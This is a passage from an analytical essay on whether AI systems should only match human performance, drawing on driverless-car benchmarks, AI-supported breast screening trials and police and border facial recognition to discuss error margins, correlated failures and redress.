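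The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant crash rates, police records are unreliable in some regions, and crash figures arrive after the government has to decide whether to let a vehicle on the road. The draft principles therefore describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, in which the careful and competent driver is someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

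An examiner can check a car's behaviour before it carries any passengers. But the department's approach assumes that cars that behave like good drivers will hurt as few people as good drivers do. Software might pass a driving test and still fail in a situation that no examiner thought to include, perhaps because no human driver would find it difficult.

### Reaction times and braking in Regulation 157

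The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) turns the same ideal into numbers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. These systems must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. Regulators can decide what is preventable by simulating a competent and careful driver in the same situation.

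The regulation offers two models of this driver, one of which has fixed reaction times. If another car cuts in from the next lane, this modelled driver responds as follows.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | The centre of the other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane |
| 0.4 seconds | The driver recognises the risk |
| 1.15 seconds | The driver starts to brake, if a collision is less than 2 seconds away |
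| 1.75 seconds | Braking reaches full strength, 0.774 g or about 7.6 m/s² |

Suppose the modelled driver is closing on the other car at 30 km/h. The gap shrinks by 9.6 metres before braking starts, by 4.5 metres while the brakes build up to full strength, and by 2.4 metres after that. The driver therefore needs about 16.5 metres to avoid a collision. If the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the collision counts as preventable, and a system that hits the car has failed. If the car cuts in 10 metres ahead, the collision counts as unpreventable.

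The regulation also has a separate rule for cut-ins, which uses the moment when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the line. If the other car holds a steady, slower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. Braking at 6 m/s² removes a speed difference of v over a distance of v²/(2 × 6), and dividing this by v gives the first term. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres.

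The other modelled driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. This driver first checks whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, would cross into the lane before the faster car had passed it. If so, the model calculates an early-warning score and a critical score, each from 0 to 1. While the critical score is 0, braking increases linearly with the early-warning score, from 0 to 4 m/s². Once the critical score rises above 0, braking increases linearly with that score instead, from 4 m/s² to a maximum of 6 m/s². The reaction time is 0.75 seconds.

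Both models are defined by precise numbers, but they may still not drive like a careful person. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both on 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded American volunteers on ordinary journeys. In each, another car cut in and the volunteer braked to avoid it. The researchers reconstructed the event, removed the volunteer's braking and let a model take over.

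With no braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The model with fixed reaction times crashed in three of those 24. It braked later than the volunteers in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, typically by half a second. The anticipating model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the volunteers in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them.

The three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. People react faster when a situation is urgent, whereas this model waits 1.15 seconds every time. The volunteers were not an elite group either, since two-thirds were under 35. The sample contained only cases in which the human driver had escaped, but this probably favours people only slightly, because just three of the 685 cut-ins the researchers started from had ended in a crash. With only three crashes in 24 cases, the true rate could plausibly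 be anywhere from about 3% to 32%.

Both faults matter for approval. The regulator will excuse crashes that ordinary people avoid if the modelled driver reacts too slowly, and will blame a system for crashes that no person could have prevented if the modelled driver brakes at every small drift in the next lane.

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, requiring them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Proposed guidance on these rules, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, doesn't prescribe how to model that driver. Manufacturers would explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and the guidance doesn't favour any one approach. This avoids fixing a faulty model in law, but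 it lets manufacturers propose the baseline for their own systems, so regulators will need to be willing to reject weak ones.

### Waymo and human crash rates

Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, compares its cars with people in two ways. One uses the crash rate of all drivers in the same places. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

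| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

(The counts and ranges are calculations from Waymo's published reductions. The ranges allow for chance in the number of Waymo's crashes but treat the human rates as exact.)

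Chance cannot explain reductions this large. It is harder to establish whether the human crash rates are right, and critics have focused on how people report crashes and whether the human rates come from similar roads.

American self-driving car companies must report every contact that causes damage or injury, but people often don't call the police after a crash. Waymo therefore raises the human injury crash rate, using a US government estimate that 32% of these crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments, so those reductions do not depend on the estimate.

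The figure for serious injuries has a different weakness. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Only three crashes have been confirmed, so if late reports confirmed three more, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

Where people drive makes a large difference to the human baseline. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would make the reduction in injury crashes look like 66% instead of 90%. Waymo uses crash records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

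Even a perfect match would cover only the places where the cars already drive. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. None of the cities gets much snow. A British regulator therefore cannot use the results to predict how the same cars would do on a country lane in January.

RoSPA, a British accident prevention charity, warned the government that overall comparisons with human drivers could hide important differences, because people's driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions. Waymo's results also vary with the type of crash. Its rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% below the human rate, but its rate of rear-end injury crashes was only 48% below. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the rear-end figure includes crashes where a human driver hit one of its cars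 from behind.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, suggests that this explains little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human drivers and 90% lower than those for people driving recent models.

Waymo produced most of this evidence. It chose the method, supplied the mileage and wrote the main papers, although journals have reviewed them. The law requires Waymo to report crashes, the federal road safety agency can investigate gaps in the reports, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can redo the calculations. An analysis by an independent group that chose its own outcomes and adjustments would be stronger evidence than a repeat of Waymo's method.

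### Waymo and the driver who never looks away

Waymo's other comparison is with a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the danger. Its engineers use this model to judge how well the software avoids collisions before release. The Department for Transport thinks such a driver may resemble the careful and competent driver, under some definitions.

There is no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Recording it is difficult because the same person may be attentive at one junction and distracted at the next. Researchers therefore have to make the comparison in simulation, where the result depends on a reaction model that can be wrong in the ways Olleja and colleagues found.

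Waymo has also tested its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the test used only situations in which people had crashed, so it could not reveal situations that people handle easily and the software does not. A face-matching test built from pairs that only one side has got wrong has the same fault.

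The crash rates allow a rough comparison with careful and competent drivers. Average drivers have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars, so careful and competent drivers would have to be about 5.6 times as safe as the average to match the cars on the same roads. If they are only two or three times as safe, the cars are better than both baselines. If a car beat the average by only 20%, we couldn't tell whether it was also safer than a careful and competent driver.

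### What the public wants and the cost of waiting

In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted safer cars, but others feared that self-driving vehicles could not meet the standard or that it would not reduce collisions. People and companies chose whether to respond, so the percentages do not measure public opinion.

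The department later commissioned six workshops with members of the public in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard, and their support grew once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. Some liked the idea of using the advanced driving test as the benchmark. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that promising driving that was better than careful and competent could significantly increase support.

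This evidence suggests that self-driving cars that only matched the average driver would disappoint many people. It does not show whether people want the cars to be twice or ten times as safe as human drivers, and the workshop participants mostly described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than the number of crashes.

A very high standard can do harm by keeping useful cars off the road. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this argument in 2017. According to Waymo's summary, RAND used several sets of assumptions to compare releasing cars that crash only slightly less often than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. It found that the earlier release could prevent more harm, a conclusion in which Waymo has an obvious interest.

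Suppose, for illustration, that a group of human drivers causes 100 deaths a year. Self-driving cars available now would cause 90, and cars available in ten years would cause 10. If releasing the early cars does not change when the better ones arrive, it saves ten lives a year, or 100 over the decade.

One reply is that deaths involving the early cars could turn the public against the technology. If a backlash delayed the better cars by two years, an extra 160 people would die, more than the early release had saved. A delay of 15 months would cancel the gain. But if experience on the road brought the better cars a year sooner, early release would save another 80 lives. So the dispute is largely about whether early release speeds up progress or slows it down.

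Another reply is that nobody may be able to tell whether the early cars are slightly safer. At the human rate of serious crashes in Waymo's cities, a company would need to drive at least 1.6 billion miles, about six times as far as Waymo has driven, to distinguish a 10% improvement from chance. If the cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, releasing them would cause 100 extra deaths over the decade instead of preventing 100, and it might take years of crash data to detect the mistake. This reply is much weaker for cars whose crash rates are already 80% below those of human drivers.

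### Two radiologists, not one

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each set of X-rays, so an AI system that matched one radiologist could still be worse than the current process. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) used both readers as the baseline.

The trial randomly assigned women to one of two groups. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 had screening with AI support and 52,872 had the standard double reading. The AI sorted the examinations into those that one radiologist would read and those that two would read, and it helped them spot suspicious areas. The trial therefore compared two complete screening processes, and its results do not show how accurate the AI is alone.

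| Outcome | With AI support | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

False alarms were equally common in both groups, at about 1.5% of the women without cancer. Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. (The headline is wrong about interval cancers, which are cancers that come to light between screenings. There were fewer of them with AI.)

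Interval cancers were the main outcome because they are the cancers screening failed to catch in time. The researchers ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin, not whether it is better. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, in this case less work for radiologists.

Double reading left 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the researchers' 20% margin allowed the AI group a rate of up to about 2.11, or 35 more cases per 100,000 women. To pass, the AI group needed the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates to lie below 1.20, so a recorded rate below the limit was not enough by itself.

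The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support passed narrowly and would have failed with a margin of 15%. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The trial was harder to pass than the 20% margin suggests. If both groups had had the same rate, the interval would have run from about 0.75 to 1.34, and the trial would have failed. With this number of women, the AI group needed about 10% fewer interval cancers than the other group to pass. A trial in which the two groups did equally well would have needed about 270,000 women to pass. A wider margin would have allowed a smaller trial but would have tolerated more missed cancers, so researchers have to set the margin before they see the results.

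The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a statistically significant difference. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. Because women were assigned at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra 76 probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment that some women never needed. The improvement held for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the place where they began, which makes it more likely that finding them early saves lives.

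### What each choice made easier or harder to show

Waymo could easily show an improvement on current driving by comparing its cars with the average human crash rate, because the authorities already count human crashes and miles. It is hard to show from this comparison that the cars equal a careful driver, and Waymo could make it only once the cars were carrying passengers.

A regulator can use a modelled driver to test thousands of dangerous situations before anyone is at risk. It is much harder to show that the modelled driver deserves to be called careful. Changing its reaction time by a few tenths of a second changes which crashes count as avoidable.

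Random assignment gave the Swedish researchers two similar groups, and they counted cancers the same way in both, so they did not have to match roads or estimate unreported crashes as in the driving comparisons. But they needed more than 100,000 women and up to two years of follow-up for each. Using two radiologists as the baseline made success harder, but also more useful to hospitals that already use double reading. A hospital with only one reader would still not know how much of the benefit to expect.

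An airport could run a similar trial by randomly sending travellers, including actors carrying other people's passports, to a gate or an officer. If the gate and the officers both accepted 14% of impostors, the trial would need about 1,400 impostor attempts at each to have an even chance of showing that the gate was no more than 20% worse.

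## Deciding when equalling people is not enough

Passing such a trial would show that a gate stops impostors about as well as officers do. The airport might still have good reasons to reject the gate or require more of it first. Parity with people can be too low a standard for several reasons, each of which needs its own test, and in a few situations it is too high.

### More comparisons, more people harmed

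A system with a lower error rate than people can still harm more people if it makes many more comparisons. Phillips and colleagues found that forensic examiners made confident false matches at a rate of 0.9%, so a unit that compared 1,000 pairs of different people a year would make nine such errors. The National Physical Laboratory's figure for Corsight's software is one false alert per 57,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,800. That rate is about 500 times lower, but a force that scanned five million faces would still get about 88 false alerts, or about 877 with a watchlist of 18,000.

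Five million is a realistic number. Police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024, according to POST.

The police can reply that errors should be weighed against results. The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25 came with 962 arrests, and the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force had scanned more than three million faces. Finding those 962 people by stopping anyone who fitted a description might have meant stopping far more innocent people. But this reply works only if the cameras lead to arrests. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces in a trial at London railway stations. The error rate was very low, with one false match, but no arrests came directly from the cameras to justify even that mistake.

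A false alert rate also leaves out people whom the cameras recognise correctly but the police stop for little purpose. In 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras led to 1,130 arrests and 925 stops with no further action, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026). Zoë Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the technology. Because false alerts are rare, most of those 925 people were presumably on the watchlist but had done nothing that required an arrest that day.

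An agency can test for volume by calculating the highest error rate it could defend:

highest acceptable rate = (errors made now + extra errors the agency will defend) / comparisons the system will make.

If the present unit makes nine errors and the agency will accept no more, a system that scans five million faces may give at most nine false alerts, or one per 556,000 faces. The Metropolitan Police's reported rate of 0.0003%, or about one in 333,000, would be too high. If the agency believes the expected arrests justify 41 extra errors, the limit rises to one in 100,000. It should publish the number of extra errors alongside the number of additional arrests it expects.

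The approval should also cap the volume of use. According to Garbett's figures, the force used its cameras 23 times in 2023 and 231 times in 2025, and nearly every watchlist was longer than the one before. Ten times as many deployments with a watchlist twice as long would produce about 20 times as many false alerts, if each deployment scanned the same number of faces and false alerts rose in proportion to the length of the list.

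### The same person failed every time

If one officer wrongly turns a traveller away, another may let him through. An algorithm that compares the same two photographs will give the same answer at every airport. Suppose a million travellers each pass through three gates, and each gate wrongly rejects 1% of them.

| Outcome | Unrelated mistakes | Identical mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong rejections in total | 30,000 | 30,000 |
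| Travellers rejected at least once | 29,701 | 10,000 |
| Travellers rejected at all three gates | 1 | 10,000 |

The error rate is 1% in both columns. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person. They divide the observed rate of systemic failures by the rate that unrelated mistakes would produce, which is the product of the separate failure rates. A result of 1 means that systemic failures happen as often as chance predicts. With identical mistakes at the three gates, the result is 0.01/0.01³, or 10,000.

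Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models that share training data are more likely to fail the same people. They trained models to predict several things about each person, such as whether someone in American census data had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate examples. The two sets of models had nearly identical error rates, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so checking error rates by group can miss it too. In one exception, an experiment with photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared foundation model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch.

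Commercial systems show the same tendency. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three companies' systems on each of 11 datasets. On one dataset, the systems had to name the expression in about 6,400 pictures of faces. They failed on 15.6%, 31.6% and 32.3% of the pictures. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have failed on the same picture 1.6% of the time, but they did so 6.6% of the time. Updates rarely fixed such shared failures. Across the datasets, cases that both rival systems got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes that an updated system could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct. Buying from a second supplier or waiting for the next version may therefore be least helpful to the people whom every system fails.

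Matching identities is a different task from naming expressions, but in the Corsight test, face recognition also made repeated errors on the same people. At a threshold of 45, the 48 false alerts came from 27 of the 401 volunteers. If the alerts had been spread at random, they would have involved about 45 people. Someone who sets off false alerts this easily and commutes past a permanent camera could be stopped repeatedly. The same could happen to Shaun Thompson, whom the software mistook for his brother, for as long as his brother stayed on the watchlist.

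People repeat each other's mistakes too, which is the best answer to this objection. Toups and colleagues also compared dermatologists with models that judge pictures of skin, and found that the dermatologists' results were more alike than the models'. However, the models' results were more alike on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists' were equally alike on all skin tones. Border officers share the other-race effect, and a very good lookalike will fool most of them.

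An agency therefore has to measure repeated failures for both officers and gates. It can have several of each check the same travellers on different days and count the travellers who fail every time. It should then find out what those travellers can do about it. Toups and colleagues point out that trying another system helps only if that system doesn't fail the same person. A staffed desk beside the gate reduces the harm to a few minutes' delay, as long as the officer doesn't run the same algorithm again.

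Second opinions can lose their value in the same way. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is the most accurate choice for each of them alone. They are concerned with screening applicants for jobs or loans, so the proof doesn't carry over directly to passport checks. But a court that asks a second forensic laboratory to check a match gains little if both laboratories rely on the same software.

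### A better option is available

Suppose a police unit's staff and its software each flag 40 innocent people a year, and a newer version of the software would flag ten for the same price. Matching the staff does not justify flagging the other 30. The agency already needs to compare a system with the best human arrangement it could afford. For the same reason, it needs to compare the system with better software, a stricter threshold, or independent judgments that it combines afterwards.

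None of these is certain to be better in practice. A newer algorithm may owe part of its score to having been trained on photographs of the same people who appear in the test. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) finds that this overlap makes accuracy at very low false match rates look about ten times better than it should. The paper estimates that about 10% of IJB-C, a public set of test images, still overlapped with training data after the standard procedure for removing overlap. NIST keeps its test photographs from developers, so a buyer should trust its results more than a supplier's own figures from a public benchmark.

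A stricter threshold removes many false matches, but reviewers may find the remaining ones harder to spot. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had scored as similar, without revealing any algorithm's decision. The researchers sorted the pairs by how strict a threshold each would pass, from a false match rate of one in 1,000 to one in a million. The volunteers caught fewer of the false matches that would survive stricter thresholds. They also did better with some algorithms' false matches than with others', although the algorithms were about equally accurate. Each algorithm contributed only three pairs of different people at each level, so a few unusual faces could explain some of the differences between algorithms.

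This finding weakens the case for a stricter threshold but doesn't overturn it. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the software's false matches from 100 to 10, but reviewers then catch only 40% of them instead of 70%. The number reviewers miss falls from 30 to 6, so a tenfold improvement in the software becomes a fivefold improvement overall. With a stricter threshold, the software also misses more people, although in the Corsight test raising the threshold by only 3.5 roughly halved the false alert rate.

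A supplier can object that something better is always on the way. Waiting for it does harm, as RAND argued about self-driving cars. If the staff in the example picked out 60 innocent people a year, and the newer version were two years away, the staff would pick out 40 more innocent people in that time than the present software would. The agency should then buy the present version on a short contract.

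So the test should cover only options the agency could have running within, say, a year at a similar cost. The agency should try these options on the same images and reject any system that makes more false matches and misses more people than another option. If one option makes fewer false matches and another misses fewer people, the agency has to explain which mistake it would rather make.

### The human record is already poor

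An AI system that did only as well as the passport officers in Sydney would accept about one impostor in seven. Researchers found that error rate when they tested the officers, and nobody chose it as a standard.

Matching a bad human process is a poor defence for an AI system, as the case of the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows. Between 2012 and 2020, its face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Staff confronted them, sometimes told them to leave, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years, citing poor safeguards and higher false positive rates in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities. If security guards had wrongly accused just as many children, the system's errors would still have been unacceptable,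 and there would have been reason to investigate the guards as well.

However, rejecting software that only equals poor staff does not improve the staff. The software may be cheaper, and the savings could pay for a second check that the staff never had. This is a good argument for accepting the software if the agency commits to spending the money that way. It is weaker if the agency signs a ten-year contract, since that could keep the error rate high for the whole term.

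The agency can ask whether it would approve the human process today if somebody proposed it as new, with known error rates. If it would not, the present rate cannot serve as the standard, and the agency needs a fixed limit like the one for the worst-affected group. Sometimes a court case or an inspection has already settled the question. Detroit agreed in its settlement with Robert Williams to stop holding line-ups based on a face search alone, so it could not defend a new system by showing that it led to no more wrongful arrests than those line-ups had.

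### Explaining and challenging a match

A traveller turned away by a border officer can ask her why, but an automated gate can produce only a similarity score. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference justifies holding software to a higher standard than people.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that it is a double standard to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. They point out that human decisions are often opaque too, and that critics overestimate how well people can explain themselves. They conclude that an algorithm should only have to give reasons, as people do to each other, and not an account of its internal workings. Face matching partly supports their argument. Most viewers could not say how they recognise a face, and even forensic examiners, who are trained to write down their reasons,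 tend to overstate the strength of the evidence.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, defend a double standard for certain kinds of decision. Face matching also gives their view some support. A lawyer can cross-examine an examiner but not a neural network. A fault in widely used software affects everyone it checks, so finding its cause matters more than finding the cause of one officer's mistakes. Engineers may also be able to repair the software once they understand the fault.

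The two positions fit different purposes. A person the police have wrongly matched needs to know that a match led to the stop, to see the two pictures, and to reach somebody who can look at other evidence and reverse the decision. He seldom needs to know how the network works. According to Garbett, Thompson was able to leave after about 30 minutes by showing officers a photograph of his passport. A regulator who wants to know why the software makes more false matches for Black women needs much more, including the software version, the threshold, the error rates for each group and perhaps access to the algorithm.

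Even the simple requirements are not always met. Garbett asked whether Londoners whom police stopped because of the cameras could have a record of the stop, for example to explain being late for work. The mayor replied that police do not have to record stopping and speaking to someone, with or without face recognition. Here the software is no worse than the human process, but both leave an innocent person with little to support a complaint. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026) proposes a single body to handle complaints and redress.

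An agency can test how hard mistakes are to correct by asking volunteers to overturn a planted false match from the software, using only the information and contacts that a member of the public would have, and timing them. Other volunteers do the same with a planted mistake by an officer. If it takes two days to correct the software's mistake and ten minutes to correct the officer's, the software and the officer are not equally good, even if their error rates are identical.

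### Objections that do not depend on accuracy

If a street camera never made a mistake, some objections to live scanning would disappear, including Thompson's. Others would remain, and the objection that cameras can record who attended a demonstration would grow stronger, because a perfect camera would do this better.

Garbett argues that scanning faces reverses the presumption of innocence by putting everyone who walks down a street into an identity parade. She compares it to taking shoppers' fingerprints because, unlike an ordinary security camera, it checks each face against a police list. She also warns that people may stay away from lawful events if they expect to be scanned. The head of the Metropolitan Police told the London Assembly in November 2025 that he would be nervous about this chilling effect at protests, though he did not rule out using the cameras there.

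The April 2026 court ruling did not settle these objections. According to the press summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the claimants argued that the policy left officers too much freedom to decide where to scan and whom to look for. The judges disagreed, because the policy allows only three kinds of use and requires an assessment of proportionality, meaning whether the benefits justify the intrusion, for every deployment. They also refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness, because the reports did not bear on whether the policy was lawful. The claimants did not argue that live scanning was unlawful in principle or disproportionate, and Page says this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use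 of facial recognition*, on the day of the judgment, that an appeal was planned.

In *Government consultation on a new legal framework*, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues tell the British government that independent regulation means accepting that some uses of the technology are disproportionate and forbidding them. They add that public acceptance depends on its reliability and on whether people think the police use it fairly and follow the rules.

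Gikay opposes bans and moratoria. He argues that they would have stopped the police from arresting more than 900 wanted people in a year and from gathering the evidence that regulators need to write good rules, including two independent studies of bias. He adds that campaigners once opposed security cameras, which many people now consider essential for solving crimes.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Gikay would bar police from using the technology for some categories of offence and would require independent approval for some deployments. Garbett wants the police to stop now, but also wants Parliament to pass a law that strictly limits live scanning to the most serious and urgent crimes. Much of the dispute is therefore about which crimes are serious enough. According to Garbett, the Metropolitan Police's arrests with the cameras are most often for theft and related offences,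 followed by breaches of court orders and similar conditions. The force's annual report lists no arrests for terrorism.

An agency can test its own plans by crossing out every objection that would disappear if the system made no errors. To answer those that remain, it has to show that the purpose is serious enough, that a less intrusive method would not achieve most of the benefit, and that someone outside the agency can refuse permission. Comparing the camera's error rate with an officer's does not help to show any of these.

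### When less than parity is acceptable

Software that does worse than people can still be worth using if no people are available to do the work. Police in New Delhi have used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Comparing 3,000 photographs of missing children with 3,000 photographs of children in care would take officers 25,000 hours, at ten seconds for each of the nine million pairs. Software that recognised only half of the children would be less reliable than a careful officer comparing a single pair of photographs, but it would still find 1,500 children nobody would otherwise have looked for. Someone would have to confirm each match by other means before handing over a child.

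The agency should check that the shortage of people is real. An airport that has cut its night shift cannot justify using the system by saying that nobody is available at night. The agency should also compare the effects of the system's errors with what would happen without the system. A missing child whom the software overlooks is no worse off than before, but a passer-by whom a camera wrongly flags is worse off.

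A lower standard is also justified when mistakes are easy to reverse. An estimated 131 million Americans use face recognition every day, for example to unlock a phone or a banking app, and someone whose phone fails to recognise them can type in a code. Suppose that a passport gate wrongly rejects 8% of honest travellers, compared with 6% for officers, and that an officer at a second desk clears each of them in two minutes. The extra rejections add an average of 2.4 seconds per traveller. If the gate saves everyone 20 seconds, most travellers will be glad of it. But the low average is misleading if the gate rejects the same people on every trip. The argument applies only to false rejections, because admitting an impostor is hard to reverse.

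The harm from a wrongful arrest is hard to undo. Police jailed a Tennessee grandmother for nearly six months after a face search wrongly connected her with bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She could not pay her bills and lost her home. An agency should therefore work out how much a mistake harms the worst-affected person as well as the average one, including how long it takes to put right.

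The third case is a lead that somebody properly checks. If people working alone would implicate an innocent person in a share h of cases, and the software does so in a share a, the check brings the total back to the human level if it catches at least

1 − h/a

of the software's wrong leads. If people are wrong in 2% of cases and the software in 5%, the check has to catch 60%. The agency must measure this on the software's own false matches, which the study by Edakoth and colleagues suggests will get harder to catch as the threshold rises. It must also measure it in normal working conditions, because police have sometimes skipped the check or treated a match as proof. A check that includes evidence unrelated to the face does not depend on anyone's skill at matching faces.

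### Setting the margin and measuring again

Before it sees any results, the agency has to use these judgments to set a margin for how much worse than the human baseline the system may perform, or how much better it must perform.

1. Set a separate margin for each kind of error. For errors that are cheap to reverse, the system may be somewhat worse than people. For serious errors, it should be at least as good, and it should be better if it will make many more comparisons, will fail the same people repeatedly or will replace a process with a poor record.
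2. Work out the margin from the number of people affected. If officers check two million travellers a year, and the agency would accept 10,000 more false rejections in return for shorter queues, the margin is 0.5 percentage points.
3. Require the whole margin of error to fall within the limit, as the Swedish breast screening trial did, so that a small test cannot pass by luck.
4. Publish the margins before the test, with the reasons for them and the name of the person who approved them.

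For very rare errors, the third step may need more data than any test can supply. Confirming a limit of one false alert per 100,000 faces, for example, would take about 300,000 independent passes without an alert. An agency with only 4,000 such passes can be confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,300, but it can limit the number of faces scanned instead. If it is willing to defend at most 50 false alerts, it could approve scanning about 67,000 faces, count the false alerts and raise the cap if the results are good enough.

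One test is not enough, because both sides of the comparison change. The Federation of American Scientists says that error rates in cooperative settings, such as unlocking a phone, have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations. At that pace, software that was among the best in 2026 would make about four times as many errors as the best software of 2030. The agency should therefore repeat the test every year, and whenever it changes the algorithm, the threshold, the cameras or the length of the watchlist. Each time, it should also check whether something better has become available.

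Oswald and colleagues warn that staff who rely too heavily on algorithms could lose their skills, so the human baseline may get worse. There is little evidence of how much face-matching ability they would lose, and the loss probably depends on the job. The passport officers in Sydney did not improve with years of service, so they may lose little by doing fewer checks. Forensic examiners may lose more, because their method takes training and time.

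If staff do get worse, a new comparison with them can make the software look better than it is. Suppose that officers accept 14% of impostors in 2026 and 20% in 2030, after four years of doing few checks, while the gate accepts 15% throughout. The gate would go from slightly worse than the officers to clearly better without having improved. The agency should therefore keep 14% as the baseline however much its staff decline, and change it only if officers or some other affordable option later do better.

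The agency can slow any decline in officers' skill by sending a small random share of travellers to officers who decide without the software, and by including actors with other people's passports among them. This gives the officers practice and the agency a fresh measurement of their accuracy. The agency should also decide in advance what it will do if the system fails a later test, such as restoring the previous version, scanning fewer faces or handing the checks back to officers. It can hand the checks back only if it still employs enough officers who can do them.
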